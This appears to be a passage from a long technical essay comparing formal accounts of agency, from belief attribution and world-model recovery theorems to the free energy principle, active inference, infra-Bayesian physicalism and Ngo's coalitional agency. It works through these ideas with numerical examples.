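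Suppose someone shuffles the objects before each trial, and the robot goes to the charger every time. A fixed direction no longer fits its behaviour, but a table giving a direction for each position of the charger can. There are 4⁴ = 256 such tables, and only one matches what the robot did. If a modeller starts out thinking the two kinds of description are equally likely, and divides the probability evenly among the 256 tables and among the four objects the robot might seek, the evidence favours seeking the charger by 64 to 1. The matching table predicts the robot's behaviour just as well, so the ratio comes entirely from how many alternatives of each kind the modeller considered.

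Virgo and colleagues defend a similar view of their own method. They argue that the observer chooses whether to attribute beliefs to a system, but the patterns in its dynamics that make the attribution possible are real. This seems right for the shuffled room, where the robot changes direction when the charger moves, whether or not the observer talks about what it is seeking.

### Questioning an agent through its goals

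Richens and colleagues use behaviour to find out what an agent must know about its environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term *world model* is still ambiguous, and even a policy can count as containing one. Richens and colleagues use the term to mean an estimate of the transition probabilities, the function T(s, a, s′) in a POMDP.

The assumptions are that the environment has finitely many states, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in. The agent takes goals as instructions. A goal can be a sequence, such as "reach the kitchen, then the hall", or a choice between sequences, and its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, but the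 agent can be built or trained in any way.

The proof asks the agent questions in the form of goals. Suppose a robot on an icy floor succeeds in stepping east from a certain square with probability 0.7. Someone gives it a choice of two goals:

- Raise the left arm, then try the step ten times and succeed at most k times.
- Raise the right arm, then try the step ten times and succeed more than k times.

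The arm that the robot raises reveals which result it treats as more likely. The chance of at most six successes is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. So an optimal robot raises its right arm for every k up to 6 and its left arm from 7 onwards. An observer who knows nothing about the ice can infer that the probability is near 0.7. Richens and colleagues prove that a procedure of this kind recovers every transition probability T with an error of at most

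$$\sqrt{\frac{2T(1-T)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If T is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, and 0.022 for depth 1,001. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If T is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is 0.0047, almost five times the probability, so an agent can do well without knowing much about unlikely transitions. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have a world model. Even if such an agent chooses perfectly, nobody can work out anything about the size of the transition probabilities from its policy.

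They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and longer records produced agents that could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. Still, a simplified version of the procedure recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error that shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This suggests the result doesn't depend on the agent being competent at every goal, though the evidence comes from one small artificial world.

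Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. The limit makes sense because an agent that chooses which arm to raise by tossing a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choice reveals nothing. Randomness loosens the bound. With T at 0.7 and δ at 0.1, the bound at depth 201 is 0.074, compared with 0.048 for a deterministic agent. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough for deterministic agents, and that the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

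The extended theorem also covers agents that can't fully observe their environment. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, an observer can recover the transition probabilities from its choices, a result Cifuentes calls counterintuitive. This is possible because the goals refer to the hidden states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. After the first action, it can do as well as possible by moving at random, since the goals don't depend on speed. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it would not need to know the hidden transition probabilities.

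The goals in these proofs are therefore very close to direct tests of T, so it is less surprising that only an agent that knows T can achieve them. Richens and colleagues say their theorem establishes that the policy contains the information about T, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent that plans badly may also know more than its behaviour reveals.

Unlike an interpretation map, this procedure gives information about the real environment, because the agent has to succeed there. Richens and colleagues note that if the agent has to do well only by the standards of its own world model, the same procedure instead recovers that model, and so the agent's beliefs, whether or not they are true.

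### Does expected utility rule anything out?

The example of the counter that bought tickets showed that a modeller can keep attributing a belief to a system by changing the goal they attribute to it. In the extreme case, the modeller can assign a utility of 1 to whatever history the system produces and 0 to every other, and conclude that the system maximises expected utility, even if it is a rock lying still. Richens and colleagues make a similar complaint about Savage's theory, which derives probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. They suggest that one could fit both even to a policy that picks every action at random, and that the fit would reveal nothing about what the agent had learned.

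Biehl and Virgo's conditions don't exclude any deterministic machine, although they look much stricter because they require both Bayesian updates and optimal actions. Suppose a hidden dial in the outside world starts in the same position as the machine's internal state and responds to inputs in the same way. If we interpret each internal state as certainty that the dial is in the matching position, the machine's beliefs always update correctly, because the dial and the internal state change together. Suppose also that the reward is 1 for the output that the machine in fact produces at the dial's current position, and 0 for any other output. Every output the machine produces is then optimal, so the machine solves this POMDP.

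Noise, by contrast, makes the conditions too strict. If faults can take a machine from any state to any other, all its states must have the same belief, and an optimal policy then gives the same output in every state. The conditions therefore reject a slightly unreliable robot that finds its charger on nearly every trial, even though they accept the rock.

Expected utility theory rules out some behaviour once the modeller restricts what utility can depend on. Suppose someone pays $1 to swap a mug for a pen, then another $1 to swap back. If she cares only about what she owns, and prefers more money to less, no utility function makes both swaps rational, because she ends up with the same mug and $2 less. If she also enjoys swapping, a utility function can easily explain both swaps. Richens and colleagues use a different restriction. They specify the goals in advance and require success at many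 of them, so an agent doesn't qualify just because some goal fits its behaviour.

Restrictions of this kind can also separate the counter's two readings. Suppose a modeller assumes that a win is worth the same at every value of d, and finds the highest price the machine will pay for a ticket at each value. If the machine is judging between 0.7 and 0.3, that price should rise by 28% between d = 0 and d = 2, because the chance of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.638. If it is judging between 0.6 and 0.4, the price should rise by only 8%. Neither percentage depends on how much a win is worth. If the modeller instead lets the value of a win vary with d, both readings can fit any prices.

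## Testing the claim that free energy already unites the two

An interpretation map lets the modeller choose what a system's internal states are about. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* would remove that choice by deriving a system's beliefs from the long-run statistics of the world around it. It holds that anything that persists behind a certain kind of statistical boundary behaves as if it infers what lies outside and acts on those inferences. If the principle is right, a description of such a system's dynamics already contains a description of an agent.

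The free energy principle is a claim about physical systems, including those that nobody designed. *Active inference*, which grew out of the same work, is also a method for building agents. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) says that its objections to the principle do not affect agents that are simply assumed to minimise free energy. Active inference could therefore work even if the principle were false.

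### From a steady state to beliefs

Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, build up the argument in four steps:

1. **A steady state.** The state x of the whole world follows a rule with some noise added, dx/dt = f(x) + noise. In the long run, the probability p(x) of finding the world in each state stops changing, though the state itself keeps moving. The *surprisal* of a state is −log p(x), so rare states have high surprisal.
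2. **A blanket.** The variables divide into external ones η, internal ones μ, and a *Markov blanket* b. Once we know b, learning μ tells us nothing more about η.
3. **Beliefs.** Each value of b has an average internal state and an average external state. If a function σ leads from the first to the second, we can read the internal state μ as a belief q_μ about the outside, with its average at σ(μ).
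4. **Action.** The blanket divides into sensory and active variables. For each sensory state, the average active and internal states minimise *free energy*.

Free energy is surprisal plus a penalty for inaccurate beliefs:

$$F(b,\mu) = -\log p(b,\mu) + D\big[\,q_\mu(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta\mid b)\,\big]$$

D measures how far the belief is from the correct probabilities given b. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two match. A system can therefore lower F by improving its belief or by moving to a more typical state. Da Costa and colleagues interpret the steady state as the system's goal, and show that the average active state then works like a standard feedback controller.

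### Two rooms and a wall

Suppose two rooms share a wall. Let η be the temperature of the left room, b that of the wall, and μ that of the right room, each measured from its own average. Suppose their steady state is Gaussian with this *precision matrix*, the inverse of the covariance matrix:

$$\Pi=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros in the corners mean that the rooms are independent once we know the wall's temperature, so the wall is a Markov blanket. Given b, each room has mean b/2 and variance 1/2. If the wall is two degrees above its average, we should expect each room to be one degree above its own. The function σ then leaves numbers unchanged, so a right room that is one degree warm "believes" that the left room is about one degree warm. Apart from a constant, its free energy is

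$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}b^2 + 2\left(\mu-\tfrac{b}{2}\right)^2$$

Free energy is lowest at μ = b/2, so the right room's average temperature always minimises it. But the left room represents the right one equally well, because swapping η and μ leaves the matrix unchanged. Neither room has a sensor, a memory or a purpose. The steps use only correlations across a boundary, which are the same in both directions.

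In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022) consider this kind of symmetry an advantage. In their account, a system modelling its surroundings and an outside observer modelling the system are two views of the same process. By "belief" they mean only a probability distribution, and they treat the principle as a method of modelling, not a claim about what things really are. Dividing the blanket into sensory and active parts doesn't remove the symmetry, because one side's actions are the other side's sensations.

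These replies make the principle consistent, but then it can't be used to distinguish an agent from a room. In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) raise the related concern that the observer may be ascribing to the system a model that the system itself doesn't implement.

### A blanket is not always a boundary

The steady state also leaves open how the rooms affect each other. Here are three possible sets of dynamics, each with independent noise of the same strength added to every variable:

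| Dynamics | Left room, dη/dt | Wall, db/dt | Right room, dμ/dt | Correlation between rooms, given b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rooms linked only through the wall | b/2 − η | (η + μ)/2 − b | b/2 − μ | 0 |
| Rooms also linked directly | 3b/2 − η − 2μ | (η + μ)/2 − b | 2η − b/2 − μ | 0 |
| Both rooms follow a wall that changes by itself | b − η | −b | b − μ | 0.2 |

The first two have exactly the steady state above, so the wall is a Markov blanket in both. But in the second, each room strongly affects the other directly. Da Costa and colleagues give a similar example whose matrix differs only in its signs.

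In the third case, the rooms have no direct link, but the wall is not a Markov blanket. Each room lags behind the wall, so its temperature depends on how warm the wall was earlier. The wall's present temperature doesn't determine its earlier temperature, so the rooms remain correlated even when the present temperature is known.

Biehl and colleagues point out that Friston's 2013 paper defined the blanket by which variables influence which, while later papers defined it by statistical independence. They prove with counterexamples that neither condition implies the other. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued in 2022 that the literature confuses the two kinds of blanket, as Pearson (2026) recounts in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* A modeller would make this mistake by finding a statistical blanket in temperature records from the directly linked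 rooms and concluding that the wall stopped the rooms from influencing each other. An embedded agent's interface has to limit influence as well as correlation.

### How many systems meet the conditions

Friston, Da Costa and Parr reply in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) that the principle applies only where both conditions hold, and admit that early versions did not make this explicit. They ensure that both hold by restricting *solenoidal flow*, the part of the motion that circulates among equally probable states, like a marble rolling round a bowl at a constant height. The direct link between the rooms is a flow of this kind. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) also excludes solenoidal coupling between the inside and the outside.

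A strict version of the restriction allows no such flow between any of the four groups of variables (external, sensory, active and internal). Biehl and colleagues prove that this restriction and the required pattern of influences together leave the groups in a chain. The sensory variables can't directly affect the internal ones, and the active variables can't directly affect the external ones, so it is doubtful that "sensory" and "active" are the right names. Friston and colleagues' more general version avoids the chain by permitting circulation between the external and sensory variables, and between the internal and active variables.

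Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examine how common suitable systems are. They study linear systems whose variables affect each other only weakly, and calculate the steady state as a series of approximations. In the first approximation, the usual loop of sensing and acting has a blanket. In the second, a link appears between inside and outside, and it vanishes only if certain products of the coupling strengths happen to cancel or the loop has a special shape. Removing the unwanted circulation requires symmetrical influences between the groups. Living things rarely meet this condition. For example, light affects the eye much more than the eye affects the light.

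Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that sparse connections don't guarantee a blanket, and derive exact conditions under which they do. One condition requires two lists of numbers, one for circulation and one for statistical links, to have no net overlap. They argue that this becomes likely in large systems where each part interacts with only a few others. If each list has five non-zero entries at random positions, the chance that the lists have no non-zero positions in common is 19% for lists of 20 entries and 98% for lists of 1,000. But they don't settle whether realistic systems are sparse in this way.

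Heins also worked with some of the critics on *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022). They found that sparse connections did not guarantee a blanket in either a pair of coupled chaotic systems or a network of interacting units. In the network, states further from thermal equilibrium tended to be further from having a blanket. This is awkward for the principle, because living things stay far from equilibrium.

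Another response applies the blanket condition to whole histories. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts much of the criticism for certain simple systems but conjectures that this version would avoid it. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) states the condition in this form. It holds for the two rooms that follow the wall because, given the wall's full history, each room's temperature depends only on that history and the room's own noise. But a room doesn't store the wall's full history, so we still need to explain how its present temperature could encode what that history implies.

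### Beliefs that are right only on average

Even with a blanket, the beliefs match the correct probabilities only for the average internal state. In the original example, the right room's temperature varies around b/2. Suppose we use it to guess the left room's temperature, as the belief reading suggests. The mean squared error is

$$E[(\eta-\mu)^2] = 0.75 + 0.75 - 2(0.25) = 1$$

Always guessing the left room's average temperature gives an error of only 0.75, and guessing b/2 from the wall gives 0.5. So the "belief" predicts the room's actual temperature less accurately than always guessing the average.

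Biehl and colleagues point out that the average internal state is a function of the blanket, so it is unclear why we should say the beliefs are inside the system. They also disprove the original version of the principle, in which the actual internal state encoded the belief. In that version, a suitable belief may not exist, and if one does, it can be arbitrarily far from the correct one.

Friston and colleagues answer that the size of the gap doesn't matter if it is the same everywhere, because adding a constant to free energy doesn't change which direction lowers it. They concede that nothing guarantees a constant gap. They also say the interpretation as inference emerges only on average, and compare this to neuroscientists averaging many brain responses to the same stimulus.

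Averaging causes a further problem, which Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues consider more important than the rarity of suitable systems. The rate at which an average changes can differ from the average rate of change. When the rooms are linked only through the wall and b = 2, the right room is on average at 1, and its average rate of change is b/2 − 1 = 0. But the wall is cooling at an average rate of 1, so the best estimate of the left room, b/2, is falling at a rate of 0.5. A theory that changed beliefs at the average rate would leave this estimate unchanged.

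The critics compare the claim about averages to the claim that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average. Even if that is true, it is little help in predicting what one animal will do next, because that depends on the animal's own history.

The free energy principle also makes it hard to describe an agent that is consistently wrong. The agent's beliefs come from the true steady state, so they are correct by construction for the average internal state. Interpretation maps allow for a consistently wrong agent and, as Virgo and colleagues point out, do not require a steady state.

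### Chemical spots that grow and divide

Pearson tested the blanket condition on a simulated chemical reaction that forms spots. The spots take in one chemical and produce another, grow, divide, compete with their neighbours and die. If any simple system has the required blankets, spots like these seem good candidates.

Pearson compared the average concentration of the second chemical in each spot's core with its average in a ring outside the spot, using about 96,000 observations. The dependence between the two averages, which is zero only if they are independent, was 0.075. Holding a blanket fixed should reduce it to about zero. Holding fixed the flow of both chemicals across the spot's edge raised it to 0.130, and holding fixed the concentrations at the edge lowered it only to 0.061.

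The rise occurs because the flow across the edge depends on the difference between the concentrations on each side. If we know the difference between two numbers, learning one tells us the other, even if the numbers were originally unrelated.

When Pearson held fixed a thicker boundary, a band of the surrounding field about as wide as a spot's radius, the spot's core was nearly independent of everything tested beyond the band. But a slightly thinner band did the same for empty disks placed between the spots. This kind of blanket comes from how chemicals spread and doesn't distinguish a spot from the space around it.

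Pearson also calculated a free energy for the spots. It rose before each division and fell afterwards, closely following a much simpler measure of how far a spot was from the typical shape. Free energy does not appear in the equations that govern the chemicals, and Pearson concludes that its rise and fall is not evidence of inference. However, Pearson used averages instead of the full chemical fields, looked at single moments, and simulated a system without noise, whereas Friston's argument assumes noise. The result therefore counts only against thin blankets around these spots.

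### Choosing by expected free energy

Active inference asks less of physics, because the designer supplies the agent's model and preferences. Variational free energy, the quantity F above, concerns past and present observations, while *expected free energy* concerns future ones, as *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) explains. For an action u, a hidden state x and a future observation o, a common form is

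$$G(u) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \tilde p(o)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(q(x\mid o,u)\,\|\,q(x\mid u)\big)\big]$$

The agent averages over the observations it expects after u. The distribution p̃ gives high probability to observations the agent is supposed to seek, so the first term is small for actions that lead to those observations. The second term lowers G for actions whose results are expected to change the agent's beliefs a lot. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(−G), so it usually but not always picks a good one.

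If we treat log p̃(o) as the utility of o, the first term of G is expected utility with its sign reversed. Minimising G therefore gives the same ranking of actions as maximising expected utility when all actions are equally informative, or when the differences in information are too small to change the ranking.

Suppose an animal can press one of two levers. The left lever gives food with probability 0.6. The right lever gives food with probability 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the position of a hidden switch. The two positions are equally likely, so the right lever's overall probability of giving food is 0.55. Let p̃ be 0.8 for food and 0.2 for no food.

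| Lever | Preference term | Information term | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 0.778 | 0 | 0.778 |
| Right | 0.847 | −0.275 | 0.572 |

Expected utility favours the left lever, while expected free energy favours the right. An agent that maximises expected utility over many rounds might also start with the right lever, because knowing the position of the switch could get it more food later. But expected free energy favours the right lever even for the animal's last choice, when the information is useless.

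The strength of the preference also matters. If the odds of food under p̃ were above about 250 to 1, instead of 4 to 1, the left lever would have the lower G. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't affect choices in expected utility theory, but here it changes how much food the animal will give up to learn something. The designer therefore has to decide how much food a given amount of information is worth.

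The free energy principle would supply preferences without a designer by treating an agent's typical states as its preferred ones. This works for body temperature but not in general. Someone with chronic back pain is typically in pain but doesn't prefer to be. Friston and colleagues describe engineering as writing down a model that defines the steady state one wants, but then the preferences come from the engineer rather than from the dynamics.

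### Predictors, copies and untaken acts

The five-and-ten problem shows how the principle treats an act the agent doesn't perform. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the five dollars and takes the ten only by accident. Taking the ten is rare in its steady state and so has high surprisal, which means that taking the five minimises free energy. If the agent nearly always took the ten, the same calculation would favour the ten. The principle describes either habit equally well, and it gives the first agent no reason to change.

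Active inference avoids this by predicting what would follow each possible action, as a POMDP planner does, but someone has to supply those predictions. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that prefers more money and learns the same amount from either act favours one box if its model treats the act as evidence, and both boxes if its model treats it as an intervention. Expected free energy doesn't determine which model is right, so the disagreement between EDT and CDT remains.

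A twin creates a problem at an earlier step, the blanket condition. Suppose a prisoner and her exact copy have each decided whether to cooperate but haven't yet moved or spoken. Nothing on the prisoner's surface shows her decision, yet we could infer her twin's decision from it. Her internal state therefore carries information about the outside that the blanket lacks, so the condition fails. If independent noise affects each twin, their decisions will gradually stop matching and the condition may hold again, but by then they are no longer copies.

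A blanket defined by whole histories could account for a predictor who scanned the agent's brain last week, provided the history includes all the information the scan carried across the boundary. It wouldn't account for twins who started out identical and have never interacted, because nothing that crossed either twin's boundary explains why they match.

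## Judging a proposed unified account

A proposed unification usually does well on the cases that suggested it. The free energy principle gives a reasonable description of how an animal keeps its temperature steady, but it breaks down for a prisoner and her twin. A fair comparison puts every candidate through the same tests:

1. It should find the agent in a description of the world that doesn't mention one. Physics has no marked boundaries, so an account that starts from a list of inputs and outputs leaves this job to the modeller.
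2. It should give the agent beliefs that fit inside the agent, with a stated guarantee. A small agent's model is always wrong somewhere, and without a guarantee nobody knows how much the errors will cost.
3. It should rank acts that will not occur. Choosing means comparing, and at most one of the acts will happen.
4. It should handle copies and predictors, because they link an agent's choice to things that the choice doesn't cause.
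5. It should survive changes to the agent's parts. Every physical agent wears out, and some rewrite themselves.
6. It should rule some behaviour out. An account that fits a rock as well as it fits a robot explains neither.
7. It should say how its recommendations relate to what the physics will do. The agent's choice is itself a physical event, so it must be possible to check one description against the other.

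An appendix to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives a narrower list of requirements. There must be classes of policies, environments and universes, each containing everything computable of its kind. Any policy in the first class, acting in any environment in the second, must produce a universe in the third. The policy of the agent that plans with these universes must also be in the first class. With several agents, fixing the policies of some must leave the rest with an environment in the second class.

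These conditions state exactly the grain of truth condition from the second test. The theory represents copies through the prior. If nearly all the prior's weight is on universes in which both players have the same policy, the result is the twin dilemma. The list takes actions and percepts as given, and Meulemans and colleagues say they leave out changes to the agent's policy, whether made by the agent or by its environment. Their list covers less than the seven tests but is more precise, so they can prove that their theory meets it.

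### Planning for the worst case

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for agents that can't assume realizability, as Kosoy explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). A hypothesis in this theory can be incomplete. It is a set of probability distributions, and the agent doesn't judge some members of the set more likely than others. The agent values each policy at its lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set, then chooses the policy with the highest value.

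Suppose one lever pays $1 with probability 0.5. The agent knows only that a second lever's probability of paying $1 is always between 0.4 and 0.7. It values the first lever at 50 cents and the second at 40, so it presses the first. A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over the range would value the second at 55 cents and press that one.

Agents that plan for the worst case can easily abandon their own plans. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A ball is drawn, and the agent wins $1 if it is yellow. Otherwise the agent bets on red or black, and wins $1 if it is right. A plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, so its chance of winning is 2/3. A plan to bet on red might win only 1/3 of the time, since there may be no yellow balls, so the agent plans to bet on black. But suppose it then hears that the ball isn't yellow,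 and disregards the yellow balls from then on. Red now has at least a 1/3 chance of winning, while black might have no chance, so the agent switches to red.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain how the infra-Bayesian update prevents this. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent keeps their value in its sums as a fixed offset. If there are B black balls, the two bets are worth

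$$\text{black: } \frac{B}{90}+\frac{60-B}{90}=\frac{2}{3} \qquad\qquad \text{red: } \frac{30}{90}+\frac{60-B}{90}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{3}$$

The second fraction in each sum is the offset. The worst case for red is still 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan. Without such a rule, an agent that could foresee its own change of mind would have a reason to restrict its later choices in advance.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind, for problems in which every round starts afresh. It had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents, and it chose the better option in Newcomb's problem.

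The theory's guarantees also use *regret*, but with an unusual benchmark. Let V\* be the highest reward per round that the true hypothesis guarantees. Over T rounds with rewards r₁ to r_T, the regret is

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

An agent that presses the first lever 100 times expects $50 and has no regret, even if the second lever would have paid $70. This standard is modest, but the agent can meet it even when the world is too complicated for the agent to describe, as long as one of its partial hypotheses is true.

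Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) introduced this setting and gave a learner whose regret grows roughly with √T for a large class of problems. With a hundred times as many rounds, total regret grows about tenfold, so regret per round falls to about a tenth. The paper left open when the learner can run efficiently. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a polynomial-time learner with the same growth rate for the special case where each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the agent's choice to the average outcome. They also proved that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for any of them would also give fast methods for a huge range of problems that currently have none. Kosoy and Pathak add that the grain of truth problem remains open, despite the progress with reflective oracles.

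### Which computations the universe runs

Infra-Bayesianism by itself is still dualistic. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, remove the fixed channels. They point out that a dualistic hypothesis needs a *bridge rule*, which says where in the physical world the agent's percepts come from and where its actions go. This gives the agent's own point of view too much importance. "When every pixel of my camera goes black, the laws of physics change" is a short hypothesis about percepts, so an agent like AIXI has to take it fairly seriously, even though a covered camera is no reason to doubt physics. As a hypothesis about physics, it is very complicated because it has to describe the camera.

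A physicalist hypothesis covers the physical state x and a table y that gives an output for every program. To find out which programs the universe runs, Kosoy and Appel add α, the set of tables that the physical world doesn't distinguish from y. A program is running if every table in α gives it the same output. If some tables in α give 7 × 9 as 63 and others as 42, nothing in the world depends on the answer, so nobody has worked it out or arranged objects in seven rows of nine.

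The *bridge transform* turns beliefs about x and y into beliefs about x, y and α. It allows a distribution over all three if:

- y always belongs to α, and
- after any rule replaces y with other tables, and we discard the cases in which the new table is outside α, what remains still fits the original hypothesis about x and y.

Suppose a hypothesis says that a lamp is red if a certain program outputs 1 and green if it outputs 0, and we see that the lamp is red. If the program weren't running, α would contain both outputs, and we could replace the 1 with a 0. That would give a red lamp with output 0, which the hypothesis excludes, so the program must be running. If the hypothesis instead said the lamp was red whatever the output, it would allow the replacement, and the program might not be running. In an intermediate case, the lamp is red with probability 0.9 for output 1 and 0.2 for output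 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for red and 0.1 for green, or 0.3 in total, and Kosoy and Appel prove that 0.3 is then the highest possible probability that the program isn't running.

The definition requires each hypothesis to be a set of distributions. If a hypothesis were a single distribution, replacing a program's output would nearly always contradict the hypothesis, so nearly every program would count as running.

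The agent locates itself by checking where its own source code is running, and on which inputs. A hypothesis can contain no copies of it, one, or many. To value a policy, the agent keeps only the cases in which its code's outputs match that policy, then takes the worst expected result among them. If the other player in a game runs the same code, both players cooperate in the cases where that code outputs "cooperate". *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 2025 revision of the theory, describes this as functional decision theory (FDT). FDT needs someone to supply a diagram of what depends on the agent's procedure, whereas in this theory the dependence is part of a hypothesis that evidence could count for or against.

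In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's hypotheses don't specify its own output, so it can suppose without contradiction that it takes either bill. But if it believed that taking the ten-dollar bill would bring nothing, it would still take the five, and nobody has proved that a physicalist agent would learn that this belief is false.

Kosoy and Appel hold the agent responsible for an act only if its code really went through the earlier steps it remembers. They exclude copies with false memories because an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn. The theory can therefore describe a blow to the head like any other physical event, but *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* acknowledges that formal guarantees require an uncorrupted memory.

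The theory also provides a score for what a program really does. Let G\* be the policy that program G carries out, L(π) the worst expected loss of a policy π, and ξ a distribution over policies to compare it with. The program's *physicalist intelligence* is

$$g = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[\,L(\pi)\le L(G^*)\,\big]$$

If one policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the program, the program scores 10 bits. As a check on the theory, Kosoy and Appel prove that a physicalist agent values policies just as a dualistic one does when both the world really is divided into agent and environment and the agent's code runs nowhere else.

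### An agent that can't dread anything

In the 2021 version, the bridge transform can show that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the world might always reveal something that depends on the program. The agent plans for the worst case, so if it wanted to avoid some computation, it would assume that computation was running whatever it did, and the preference could never affect its choices. The agent therefore has to act as if running more computations never makes things worse, which is called the *monotonicity principle*.

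Suppose an agent can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. It can prefer red to green, but it can't rank seeing the green room below seeing nothing. If the agent is selfish, it must treat death as the worst possible outcome and can never consider an extra copy of itself bad. More generally, such an agent can't rank any world below an empty one, though most people can easily imagine a world that is worse than an empty one.

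Kosoy and Appel consider several responses to the monotonicity principle: humans may not be perfect physicalists, the formalism may be wrong, or we may have to accept the principle. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that, with some further assumptions, the principle follows from infra-Bayesianism in general, and counts this as a significant flaw.

The 2025 revision removes the restriction from the physicalist theory and rebuilds the agent's beliefs from the cases in which as few computations as possible are running. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar step and expected it to interfere with learning. Oddly, under the new rule, learning more can add a possibility that the agent had excluded. For example, an agent that knows nothing about a program's output or how the output relates to physics concludes that the program is certainly not running. If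 it then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is running.

According to the revision, the biggest remaining gap is the lack of a theory of learning. The regret bounds for levers don't apply to physicalist agents, because nobody has yet defined regret for such agents in a way that allows learning.

### Agents made of bargaining parts

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, proposed a different kind of unification in 2025. He wants a *scale-free* theory, one that applies equally to a mind's parts, a person, a company and a country.

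Ngo has two complaints about expected utility theory as a description of single agents. It treats beliefs and goals as separate, although both use the same concepts and change when those concepts change. It also says little about habits that an agent learns by trial and error before it knows why they work. A further complaint concerns groups. John Harsanyi proved that, under plausible assumptions, an agent formed by merging several utility maximisers maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and value every slice equally. The merged agent gives all the cake to whichever of them has more weight. If their weights are equal, it doesn't care how the cake is divided, so a tiny bribe could decide the division.

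Critics answer that such agents might welcome an all-or-nothing deal. Suppose the merged agent's budget will buy ten cakes for whichever agent is cheaper to supply, or six for the other, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one. Splitting the budget evenly gives each an average of four cakes, while spending it all on the cheaper one gives each an average of five. Ngo replies that both would then have a reason to misreport their costs, and that the loser would want to back out. The critics are right about ideal agents that can verify each other's costs and enforce their agreements but, as Ngo points out, a theory of real coalitions can't assume that agents can do either.

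Ngo prefers active inference's account of beliefs and goals because it treats a goal as a belief too rigid for evidence to change. But active inference doesn't explain how goals compete inside one agent. Ngo therefore proposes *coalitional agency*, in which an agent consists of parts that bargain with each other. The parts bet on a prediction market, as in logical induction, and the prices are the agent's beliefs. They bid for control of its actions, as in the auction that Oesterheld and colleagues designed. They vote on its values, and the favourite on one randomly drawn ballot wins.

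Ngo wants these procedures to be *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each part does best by following them honestly. The standard example, "I cut, you choose", does not meet this condition. Suppose half of a cake is chocolate and half is vanilla, the chooser likes only chocolate, and the cutter likes both equally. An honest cutter would make two pieces of equal size. A cutter who knows the chooser's tastes can cut off just over half of the chocolate, let the chooser take it, and keep almost three quarters of the cake.

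The random ballot has a similar problem once the parts can make deals, which Ngo expects them to do. Suppose one part's ballot is drawn with probability 0.6 and the other's with probability 0.4. Each part values its own favourite at 1, the other's at 0, and a compromise at 0.7. If both vote for their favourites, their expected values are 0.6 and 0.4. If both vote for the compromise, they get 0.7 each. But if only one part breaks the deal, it expects 0.88 if it is the larger part and 0.82 if it is the smaller. Each does better by breaking the deal whatever the other does, so the parts are in a prisoner's dilemma. A theory in which agents are formed by bargains between their parts needs to explain how the parts manage to keep those bargains.

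*Hierarchical Agency* asks for a theory similar to Ngo's. It requires agents at every level to be of the same type, and rejects theories in which agents vote and the result is merely a contract. Ngo's proposal could meet this requirement, because the prices and votes give the coalition beliefs and goals of its own.

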